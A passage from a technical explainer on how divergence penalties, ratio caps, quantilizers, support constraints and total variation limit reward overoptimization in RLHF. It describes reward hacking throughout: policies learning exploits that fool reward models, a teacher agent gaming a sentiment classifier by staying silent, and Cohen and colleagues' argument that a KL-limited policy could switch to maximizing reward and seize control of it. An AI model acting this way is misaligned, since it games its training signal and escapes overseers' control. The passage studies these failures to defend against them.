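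If ε is the root-mean-square reward error under the reference, the best guarantee on the shortfall of best-of-n, with an ideal n, is proportional to ε^(2/3), while chi-squared sampling achieves √C × ε. For ε = 0.001, and ignoring the other factors, these bounds are 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for chi-squared sampling. No algorithm can improve on the chi-squared guarantee by more than a constant factor, because for any method and any attainable C of at least 16, there are cases in which the method falls short by at least ¼√C × ε. Chi-squared's role therefore comes from the problem itself rather than from one proof technique, at least when the mean squared error is all that developers know about the reward model.

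These are worst cases, however, and best-of-n matches the better rate when the comparison policy has no very large density ratios. In the running example, best-of-n reaches a true reward of 0.94 at n = 43, slightly above chi-squared's peak of 0.89.

The experimental results are also mixed. Huang and colleagues compared the chi-squared method with best-of-n, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini, three sets of math and science questions, and four reward models. With the weakest reward model on grade-school math, picking the best of 8,192 responses lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%. The chi-squared method had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of question set and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favored the chi-squared method, because they reported its results at the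 best β but kept best-of-n at 8,192 draws.

### Experiments with Rényi penalties

Zhang and colleagues compared KL with Rényi penalties in two reinforcement learning experiments. In the first, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for up to 1,500 steps against a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, using Rényi orders from 1 to 10. Reward model scores tend to be light-tailed on ordinary text, so they made the tails heavier by raising each score's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes a few extreme scores dominate training.

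A separate reward model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. Under KL, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. At orders 2 to 10, the gold score rose and then leveled off.

In the second experiment, mentioned earlier, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters learned token sequences that fool a reward model. Nobody altered the scores, so any heavy tail came from the exploitation. Under KL, the attacked model's score kept rising while a second reward model's score rose and then fell. At orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and leveled off, and the upper tail of the rewards was lighter, especially at order 4.

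These results agree with the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the order. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 throughout, and since a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, a higher order at the same β is also a stronger penalty. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented the collapse. They also tested adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards, but only with orders 2 to 10, so there was no KL run for comparison.

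The gold scores have weaknesses too. In both experiments they came from other reward models, which may share some of the first model's errors, and no people judged the responses. In the second experiment the gold model's input included only the answer and not the prompt, so its scores couldn't reflect whether the answer was relevant.

### Estimating the penalty

The large density ratios that make chi-squared protective also make it hard to measure. A sample of 100 responses from E has a 37% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the estimated chi-squared divergence is −0.01 instead of the true 0.98. Each exploit in the sample adds about 1 to the estimate. A KL estimate from the same sample would miss the exploits too, but the sampled penalty for an exploit is only 4.6 under KL, compared with 100 under chi-squared. When ratios run into the billions, a single response can outweigh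 all the others in a training batch. Higher orders are even more fragile because they raise the ratio to a higher power. This is a reason for caution about the divergences that Zhang and colleagues plot, which they estimated on only 16 prompts.

Chi-squared divergence can grow exponentially with response length. If a policy changes each of 500 tokens independently, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 per token, the divergence for the whole response is 1.01^500 − 1, or about 144. The order-2 Rényi divergence is about 5, because its logarithm turns the product of per-token factors into a sum. A chi-squared limit that seems loose for short answers may therefore rule out almost any change to long ones.

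### Collecting new comparisons during training

All these guarantees assume a fixed reward model. In online RLHF, developers collect new comparisons on the policy's own responses as it changes, which can expose errors that the original data missed. In the running example, we would expect 0.2 of every 1,000 pairs of responses from the reference to contain an exploit, compared with about 20 of every 1,000 pairs from E.

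*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* analyzes this setting for a broad class of penalties. It proves that, over T rounds, one algorithm's total shortfall grows only in proportion to log T and a second algorithm's policy comes within about 1/T of the optimum. The second algorithm favors responses whose probabilities would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. The proofs cover chi-squared mixed with KL, but not pure chi-squared or total variation, because those two can push probabilities to zero.

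The constants in these bounds are smaller for the mixed penalty than for KL because a small reward error changes the policy less. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, an error of δ changes the logarithm of the density ratio w by δ/β under KL and by δ/(β(1 + 2w)) under the mixed penalty. For an output already 100 times as likely as under the reference, the effect of a new error is 201 times smaller under the mixed penalty than under KL.

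A smaller constant in an upper bound doesn't prove faster learning, but simulations with 10 possible actions also favored the mixed penalty. But both the theory and the simulations measure the shortfall against the best *penalized* policy, so a penalty that kept the model almost unchanged could score very well because there would be little to learn.

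## Ratio caps and support constraints

A ratio cap puts the same upper limit, B, on the density ratio of every output:

trained probability ≤ B × reference probability

A bound on Rényi divergence becomes a cap on the density ratio as the order goes to infinity. In the running example, the largest density ratio is 2 for G and 100 for E, so any cap of at least 2 but less than 100 permits G and forbids E.

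The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let harm be any quantity that is never negative, such as the number of people a response misleads. Then

average harm under the trained policy = average of (density ratio × harm) under the reference ≤ B × average harm under the reference

Developers don't have to know what the harm is, how large it can get or which outputs cause it. No weaker condition would limit the growth of every possible harm to a factor of B, because if some output's ratio exceeded B, a harm that only that output caused would grow by more than that.

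Capping the probability ratio at B also limits KL to log B and chi-squared to B − 1, but limiting either divergence to that value doesn't enforce the cap. If exploits make up 0.01% of the reference policy's responses, a cap of 10 keeps them at or below 0.1%, whereas a KL limit of log 10, or 2.3 nats, lets them reach 32%.

### Quantilizers

The policy that earns the most proxy reward under a cap of B multiplies the reference's probability for the highest-scoring output by B, does the same for the next highest, and continues until the probabilities sum to one. This means drawing at random from the top fraction q = 1/B of the reference's outputs. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such a policy a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her result that drawing from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference's,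 and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

| Cap B | Share of good answers | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | 10% | 0.01% | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.02% | 0.202 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.009 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 1.090 | 0.890 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% | 1.900 | −0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 10 | −10 |

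True reward peaks at B = 10, where the top tenth of the reference's outputs consists of exactly the good answers and the exploits. The model becomes worse than the reference only when B exceeds about 820, roughly 80 times the best cap. Like best-of-n, a quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so scoring exploits at 10,000 would change only the proxy column. The drawback is the same as with chi-squared but more severe, since a cap of 10 would also limit breakthroughs as rare as the exploits to 0.1% of responses.

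*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that lowering q seems to improve performance, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. The table fits this pattern, since the proxy reward keeps rising as q falls.

Developers can enforce a cap without training by drawing N responses from the reference, ranking them by proxy reward and returning one of the top qN at random. Each draw has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being returned, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Best-of-n is the special case that always returns the top response, so its density ratio never exceeds n. But it achieves less true reward than its cap allows. In the running example, best-of-10 has a true reward of only 0.64, because more than a third of its batches contain only ordinary answers. Choosing at random among the top 100 of 1,000 responses has the same cap of 10 and a true reward of about 0.95.

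A trained policy isn't guaranteed to respect a cap on its density ratio to the reference policy. Developers can't confirm by sampling that it does, because the largest ratio may occur on an output so rare that no test sample contains it.

The cap also has to apply to the whole course of action, because per-step caps compound. If each of 500 tokens may become 1.1 times as likely, the whole response may become 5 × 10^20 times as likely. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and compounding is one reason to expect this.

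### What the optimality argument assumes

Taylor also proved that quantilizers give the best possible guarantee under certain conditions, which *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends. Suppose the proxy never underrates an output, and developers know only that its average error under the reference is at most k. For any policy whose largest density ratio is B,

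lowest possible true reward = average proxy reward − B × k

In the worst case, all the error is on the output with the largest ratio. If the reference produces that output with probability p, an error of k/p on it averages k under the reference and B × k under the policy. Among all policies whose largest ratio is B, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward, so it also has the best guarantee. In the running example, k is 0.002, and at B = 10 the guarantee is 1.009 − 0.02 = 0.989. This equals the policy's true reward because exploits have the largest ratio, 10.

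The condition that the proxy never underrates an output is hard to relax. If the proxy may underrate outputs by up to c, the guarantee drops by a further (B − 1) × c, because slightly underrating most outputs leaves room to overrate another one by more without changing the average. With c = 0.1 and B = 10, the guarantee in the running example falls to 0.089, which is below the 0.099 guaranteed by leaving the model alone.

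Carey considers two other cases. If the proxy can underrate outputs without limit but overrate them only up to some maximum, the best guarantee comes from either full optimization or plain imitation of the reference, never from anything in between. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee. So the case for quantilizers is strong when developers fear hidden costs that the proxy leaves out, but weak when the proxy is simply noisy.

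Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. The quantilizers were networks that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a car had to climb out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for moving right. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball game in which the true reward subtracted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward.

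Imitating the top 1% of demonstrations worked substantially better than plain imitation on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was pinball, the only task in which the proxy never underrated anything and so the only one with a guarantee. Too little data may have been part of the problem, since the top tenth of the 380 pinball demonstrations is only 38 games.

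### Support constraints

The support of a policy is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A support constraint requires the trained policy to produce only outputs in the reference's support, or only outputs to which the reference gives at least some threshold probability. It does not restrict how the trained policy distributes probability among those outputs.

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a support constraint bans exploits in the running example and lets the policy give good answers every time. The policy's true reward is then 1, which is the maximum and slightly more than any ratio cap achieves. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, exploits are inside the support, and a policy that maximizes the proxy produces only exploits. A support constraint therefore protects completely against errors outside the support, however large they are, but gives almost no protection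 against errors inside it.

The idea of a support constraint comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try new actions. Standard algorithms estimate an action's value partly from the value of the best next action. If the data don't include that next action, its estimated value is a guess, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favors guesses that are too high. The agent never tries the action, so it never discovers the mistake. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) named this extrapolation error. Its remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), trains a generative model on the recorded actions and considers only actions that this model proposes.

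Staying close to the recorded behavior in KL would also avoid unfamiliar actions, but it would preserve the recorded agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent faced 50 decisions and picked the better of two actions only 10% of the time. A policy that always picks the better action has a KL divergence of 50 × log 10, or 115 nats, and a density ratio of 10^50. Yet the data contain many examples of every action it takes, and so provide good evidence of what those actions achieve. When the reference is mediocre, a new policy doesn't need to match its action frequencies, but should stick to actions the reference took often enough for the data to show their results.

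*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) puts this into practice with BEAR, which searches for the best policy with the same support as the data. An exact search is intractable, so BEAR limits the maximum mean discrepancy between the policy and the data, which compares two distributions by the average similarity of samples drawn from them. With few samples, this discrepancy turned out to be close to what it would be if the data were uniform over its support, so it depends mostly on which actions occur in the data and only a little on how often.

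*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that the case for this substitute is largely empirical, and reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrow data sets. It also objects to the constraint itself because an agent confined to recorded actions can't benefit from generalizing beyond them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing offline algorithms trained on data from a single policy failed to outperform that policy.

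### Where a language model's support ends

Because a language model gives every response a positive probability, a strict support constraint forbids nothing. Developers have to set a minimum probability instead, but this doesn't work for whole responses. If a typical token has a probability of one half, an ordinary response of 500 tokens has a probability of about 10^(−150). Ten tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, have a probability of 10^(−50). Any threshold low enough to permit the ordinary response also permits the gibberish. Ratio caps avoid this problem because they compare the same response's probabilities under the trained policy and the reference.

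A threshold on each token is more practical, but it can reject normal responses and allow harmful ones. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 1% at each step, 99% of the reference's own 500-token responses contain at least one of them. A harmful response can also consist entirely of plausible tokens. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 blocks an exploit that depends on one token with a probability of 1 in 100,000, but allows an equally rare exploit that takes five successive choices with a probability of 1 in 10 each.

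Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, use a per-token threshold in their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO). They define support by the reward model's training data rather than by the reference policy. This makes sense if the goal is to stay where the reward model has evidence, because the reference policy may produce responses that annotators never compared and may seldom produce some of the good responses that they did compare.

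BSPO keeps the part of the reward model that predicts the next token, which developers normally discard, and trains it on the responses in the comparison data. The same network then scores responses and estimates how likely each token is in that data. During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates how much reward to expect after each token. BSPO replaces this estimate with −15, which is lower than any real reward, only when the token's probability in the comparison data is 1 in 10,000 or less.

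Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version, with a threshold of zero, converges to the best policy within the support, as measured by the proxy. The theorem therefore does not protect against proxy errors inside the support.

They first checked whether support predicts the proxy reward model's accuracy. They collected responses from three runs of ordinary PPO, paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt, and compared the proxy's preference with a gold model's. When the PPO response contained only supported tokens, the two preferences matched in 72% to 76% of pairs, about the same as on the proxy's test set. When it contained unsupported tokens, they matched in 58% to 62% of pairs, which is still better than chance.

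In the main experiments, Dai and colleagues relabeled 30,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter gold model and used proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with BSPO, PPO with and without a KL penalty, two methods that combine four reward models, and one that caps the proxy reward. The gold score kept rising under BSPO with all three proxies and ended higher than under any other method, while most of the others overoptimized. BSPO also moved farther from the initial policy in KL than penalized runs whose gold scores had already begun to fall. This is good evidence that the same KL divergence can be safe or unsafe depending on where the policy moves.

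They also trained on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows each policy's win rate against the initial model.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

This test had no run with a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether a well-tuned penalty would have done as well.

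BSPO prevented overoptimization with thresholds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but improvement was slower at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Dai and colleagues suggest that the highest threshold rejected legitimate tokens and the lowest allowed unfamiliar ones. BSPO also outperformed the other methods when they randomly corrupted 15% of the labels and when they used a second, smaller data set. None of these experiments included a deliberate exploit made of familiar tokens, which a per-token threshold is least able to handle.

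### Harm that the reference already does

Every guarantee so far is relative to the reference. A policy identical to the reference satisfies any distance limit, so these limits don't remove harm that the reference already does. If the reference in the running example answers a million prompts a day, it produces about 100 exploits a day, and a ratio cap of 10 allows about 1,000. MIRI likewise notes that quantilization depends strongly on how developers specify the base distribution.

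A KL penalty can even slow the removal of such harm. Suppose developers correct the proxy so that it scores exploits at −10. With β = 10, the optimal policy still produces an exploit about once in 27,000 responses, compared with once in 10,000 before. Caps and support constraints don't have this drawback because they put no lower limit on the density ratio, but the reduction still has to come from the reward or a better reference.

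### When the reference is an imitation

The reference is usually a model that learned to imitate the people developers trust, or to imitate human text in general, rather than those people themselves. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this difference can make a KL limit fail even when the people never do anything dangerous and the imitator is an ideal learner.

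Training an imitator typically makes KL(people || imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(trained || imitator) small. Developers also want KL(trained || people) to be small, but the first two don't guarantee this, because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the trained policy copies the imitator exactly. Then KL(people || imitator) is about 0.01 and KL(trained || imitator) is 0, but KL(trained || people) is infinite.

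Cohen and colleagues argue that more data often wouldn't fix a 1% error in a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how people behave, weighting each by its prior probability and its fit to the data. In a situation unlike any in the data, it has to give some probability to actions that people would never take, because nothing it has observed rules them out. Training can then select those actions and make the policy more likely to take them.

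Two further premises make the problem severe. Policies that nearly maximize a reward are simple, because a short program that searches for whatever earns the most reward is enough to describe them. And a good Bayesian learner favors simple hypotheses, so in a new situation it is especially unlikely to rule out simple behavior.

Cohen and colleagues make this exact with Solomonoff induction, an idealized learner that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives a program of L bits a prior weight of 2^(−L). Any hypothesis about people's behavior has a twin that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens and then predicts reward-maximizing behavior. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the reward, the event, one technical quantity and a few lines of code, so its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. No amount of data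 from before the event can change that ratio, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then.

When the event does happen, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. A policy that switches to maximizing the reward then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

Δ × log 2 nats

For Δ = 20, this is 13.9 nats. The trained policy could imitate people until something simple and new occurred, then pursue near-maximal reward for the rest of its existence without exceeding this KL. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events more complex to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so developers could hardly ever loosen the limit safely.

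The result is limited because Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute and real language models only loosely resemble it. The theorem also shows that a policy exists, not that training would find it, and it is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, because the surest way to get maximal reward may be to take control of the reward from people.

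#### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument in an experiment. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and its reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the imitator from which they measured the agent's KL divergence. They first tried a fixed KL penalty on each token, but the penalty was either too weak to restrain the agent once it found a high reward or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation.

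With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, which earns half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue, so staying silent used very little more. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently.

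GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, because the agent used most of its budget at the start. An agent's behavior can therefore change completely even when its average KL per token is low.

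A policy that always does something the imitator does once in 22,000 conversations has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent is farther from the source of the data than from the model that imitates it. Their claim is a guess about the training data, and web text does contain badly formatted transcripts. As they acknowledge, the experiment also doesn't test the premise that reward-maximizing policies are simple. Silence is simple whether or not such policies generally are. The experiment does show that an optimizer can, with only a small KL divergence, push an imitative model into simple behavior that the model then continues by itself.

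#### Capping the ratio, or asking for help

A ratio cap protects better here than a KL limit. Suppose the imitator gives a harmful plan a probability of one in a million, although people would never follow it. A cap of 100 keeps the trained policy's probability of following the plan to 1 in 10,000, while a KL limit of 1.06 nats lets it reach 1 in 10. But the cap still allows up to 100 times the harm the imitator would do. The imitator may do far more harm than people would, and developers can't use the people's record to find out how much.

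Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps only the hypotheses that are still reasonably probable, and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The pessimistic imitator gives A 0.6 and B 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that it asks a person for help rather than acting.

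If the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than people would. For any trained policy, then,

KL(trained || pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(trained || people)

and a limit on the first is also a limit on the second. The same reasoning carries ratio caps and support constraints over from the imitator to the people. An action that people would never take gets a probability of zero, so any policy with a finite KL divergence avoids it completely.

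The correct hypothesis stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the cutoff for dropping hypotheses is below δ times that hypothesis's prior weight. Nobody knows this weight, and it could be tiny, so a cautious developer would have to set a very low cutoff and keep a very large set of hypotheses. These would disagree more, so the agent would ask for help more often. The requests eventually become rare, in the sense that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. That still permits a great many requests, and someone has to be available to answer them.

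No one can run the pessimistic imitator as defined, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical version to test. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses. Where catastrophe is possible, though, they are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that it covers all the hypotheses that matter. They also accept that keeping a system close to human behavior may limit how far it can surpass people.

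## Total variation, which counts how much probability moves

KL, chi-squared and ratio caps all depend on how many times more likely an output becomes. Total variation depends only on how much probability moves. It has three equivalent definitions:

total variation = ½ × sum over outputs of |trained probability − reference probability|
= the largest gap between the two policies' probabilities for any set of outputs
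= the lowest possible chance of a mismatch when drawing one output from each policy

Both policies' probabilities sum to one, so the total increase in probability equals the total decrease, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. The set of outputs with the largest gap in probability consists of those that became more likely, so its gap is the total increase. In the last definition, the two draws don't have to be independent. The probability that both draws are a given output is at most the smaller of the two policies' probabilities for it. The best pairing reaches that maximum for every output at once, so the draws match with a probability of one minus the total increase.

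For the two policies in the running example, with the terms in the order ordinary answers, good answers, exploits:

G: ½ × (0.0999 + 0.0999 + 0) = 0.0999
E: ½ × (0.0089 + 0.0010 + 0.0099) = 0.0099

E is about nine times as far from the reference as G under chi-squared, but a tenth as far under total variation. Any limit on total variation that permits G therefore also permits E.

### Scores with a bounded range

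Suppose a score always lies within a range of width w. If we pair the draws from the two policies as well as possible, they differ only as often as the total variation, and when they differ their scores are at most w apart. Therefore

change in average score ≤ w × total variation

The reward error in the running example ranges from 0 to 20. For E, the bound on the rise in average error is 0.198, which equals the actual rise. For G, the bound is 2.0, but the actual rise is zero.

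A total variation limit just wide enough to permit G would let exploits reach 10% of responses and raise the average error by 2.0, about 20 times what G gains in proxy reward. The corresponding increases in average error were 0.067 for chi-squared and 0.23 for KL. If the error has no maximum, total variation gives no bound on this increase, as the earlier worst-case formula shows.

### Pinsker's inequality

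A small KL divergence implies a small total variation. To prove this, take a score that is 1 on every output that became more likely and 0 on the rest. Its average rises by exactly the total variation. Its range has width 1, so the square-root bound for KL applies with σ = ½ and gives

total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

This is Pinsker's inequality. It holds for forward KL too, because swapping the policies doesn't change the total variation. The bounds for G and E are 0.15 and 0.13, which is fairly tight for G and very loose for E. Above 2 nats the bound is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which replaces the right-hand side with √(1 − e^(−KL)), gives a bound that stays below 1 but is already 0.997 at 5 nats.

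But a small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a single response that the reference produces with probability 10^(−150), and otherwise behaves like the reference. The total variation is 0.01, but the KL divergence is 3.4 nats. If the reference never produced the response, the KL divergence would be infinite and the total variation would still be 0.01.

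### The best policy under a limit

Moving a unit of probability from one output to another raises the average proxy reward by the difference in their scores, and every such move counts equally toward the total variation limit. The policy that maximizes proxy reward within the limit therefore takes probability from the lowest-scoring outputs and gives all of it to the highest-scoring one, however rare that output was under the reference policy.

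| Limit on total variation | Share of exploits | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.01% | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 | 1.01% | 0.201 | −0.001 |
| 0.1 | 10.01% | 1.101 | −0.901 |

The true reward starts at zero and falls by ten times the limit. Total variation is the only distance so far with no setting at which training against this proxy improves on the reference. Making exploits rarer wouldn't help. If only one in a trillion of the reference's responses were an exploit, a limit of 0.1 would still lead to a true reward of about −0.9.

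A penalty on total variation is even cruder, because the policy jumps abruptly as the penalty's weight β changes. Each unit of probability moved from ordinary answers to exploits adds 10 to the reward and β to the penalty. If β is above 10, the policy doesn't change. If β is just below 10, every ordinary answer becomes an exploit, and if it is below 9, the good answers do too. A limit of 0.1 on total variation corresponds to β = 10 exactly, where moving any amount of probability from ordinary answers to exploits is equally good, so developers can't reproduce the limit by tuning the penalty.

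Total variation does best when the rare high-scoring output really is good. If exploits were breakthroughs worth 10 points, a total variation limit of 0.1 would allow a policy with a true reward of 1.10, about 11 times the reference's. That policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

### When limiting frequency is enough

Total variation limits how often behavior changes. At a distance of 0.01, we can pair the two policies' responses so that 99 in 100 are identical, and the probability of any kind of response changes by at most one percentage point. If the worst possible response does at most H harm, the average harm rises by at most 0.01 × H. This is plenty of protection for a system that recommends films, where the worst outcome is a wasted evening. But the same limit lets an agent that can delete a company's records do so once in every 100 tasks.

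A ratio cap keeps rare behavior rare, but a small total-variation limit is better at preserving common behavior. With a ratio cap of 2, a habit that appears in 40% of responses can spread to 80%, while a total-variation limit of 0.01 holds it to at most 41%.

Total variation is also easy to estimate. It equals the average of 1 − 1/(density ratio) under the trained policy, with negative values counted as zero. Each sampled value lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 responses give a standard error of at most 0.016. This bound also keeps a single response from dominating the estimate, which can happen with chi-squared.

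### Trust regions around the previous policy

Reinforcement learning mainly uses total variation to keep each training step within a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one that data from the current policy can still predict their rewards. The region is recentered after every update, so in the running example, 100 updates with a total variation of 0.01 each are enough to go from the reference to a policy that produces only exploits.

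The theory starts with Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which considers an agent that moves between states and discounts a reward t steps ahead by a factor of γ^t. An action's advantage in a state is how much better it is than the current policy's average choice there. The gain from changing policy depends on the advantages of the new policy's actions in the states it reaches, but the data come from states the old policy reached.

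Their solution is to follow a proposed policy with probability α at each step and the old policy otherwise. They prove that

improvement ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)))

where A is the proposed policy's average advantage in the old policy's states and ε is the largest size of its average advantage in any one state. The estimate goes wrong only when the agent departs from the old policy after having already departed earlier. For small α, the gain is therefore proportional to α and the possible loss to α², so a small enough step always helps if A is positive. The steps can be tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and A = 0.1, the recommended α is 0.00025.

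Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), extended this from mixtures to any new policy. They replace α with the largest total variation between the old and new action probabilities in any state. If that is at most α, we can pair the two policies' choices so that they disagree at most a fraction α of the time, and much the same argument goes through:

new policy's return ≥ estimated return − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²

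with ε now the largest advantage of any single action, ignoring sign. They then use the fact that total variation squared is at most KL, a looser form of Pinsker's inequality, to replace α² with the largest KL(old || new) in any state. KL is smooth around the old policy, which suits their optimizer, whereas total variation has a kink there.

Following the bound exactly would still make the steps very small, because the coefficient on KL is 39,600 × ε at γ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues instead set a hard limit on the average KL over states, since a separate limit for every state is impractical. Their experiments use a limit of 0.01 nats. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) justifies using the average by showing that average total variation is at most √(average KL / 2), or about 0.07 at this limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) also bounds how much a step within the average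 KL limit can lower performance.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for language models, without discounting. For responses of T tokens and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction is 2T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any token. With 1,000 tokens and a total variation of 0.001, the correction is about 2, which is the entire range of the reward. The bound explains why small steps are safer but guarantees little at realistic lengths. All these bounds concern the reward used in training, so a step that is safe by their standard can still make exploits more common.

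### What PPO's clipping limits

PPO replaces TRPO's constraint with a simpler rule. For each sampled action, it computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to that of the policy that generated the data. It then maximizes the average of

the smaller of: ratio × advantage, and (ratio clipped to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

where ε here is a setting, often 0.2. Once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely, making it more likely still earns nothing. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared this with KL penalties on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping scored 0.82, the best KL penalty 0.74, and training with neither −0.39.

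The connection with total variation is the identity

total variation = ½ × average of |ratio − 1| under the old policy

If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) treats clipping as a heuristic limit on total variation. But *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that clipping doesn't strictly bound the ratios. Clipping removes the incentive to move one sample's ratio further, but updates for other samples can still push that ratio outward. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) considers it enough for a total-variation trust region to keep ratios between 0.5 and 2, which limits total variation to at most one third.

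Qi and colleagues criticize PPO for estimating how far the whole distribution has moved from the ratio of new to old probability for one sampled token. Raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although it moves only 0.1% of the probability. Lowering another token's from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows, although it moves 19%. Their method, DPPO, blocks an update when the sampled token's probability has already changed by more than a fixed amount and the update would push it further.

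They tested DPPO on 1,460 math problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already sometimes solve. It reached nearly perfect scores, while training without a trust region collapsed. Most of the damage came from at most 0.5% of updates, which cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 in poorly scored responses. Blocking only these updates stabilized training. This is good evidence that large changes in probability destabilize training, whatever the ratio.

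When the reward is faulty, however, PPO's tight limit on rare tokens may be useful. Suppose an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 0.0001. If clipping held exactly, the token would need 26 updates to reach 1%, whereas a limit of 0.15 on the absolute change would let it reach 15% in one. Qi and colleagues mostly used math problems with checkable answers, where such exploits are less of a concern. In two runs with a learned reward model, DPPO reached a higher reward than GRPO, a PPO variant that compares each response with others to the same prompt, but this was the proxy reward. One of the trained models also did well on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark.

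### A smooth limit on probability shifts

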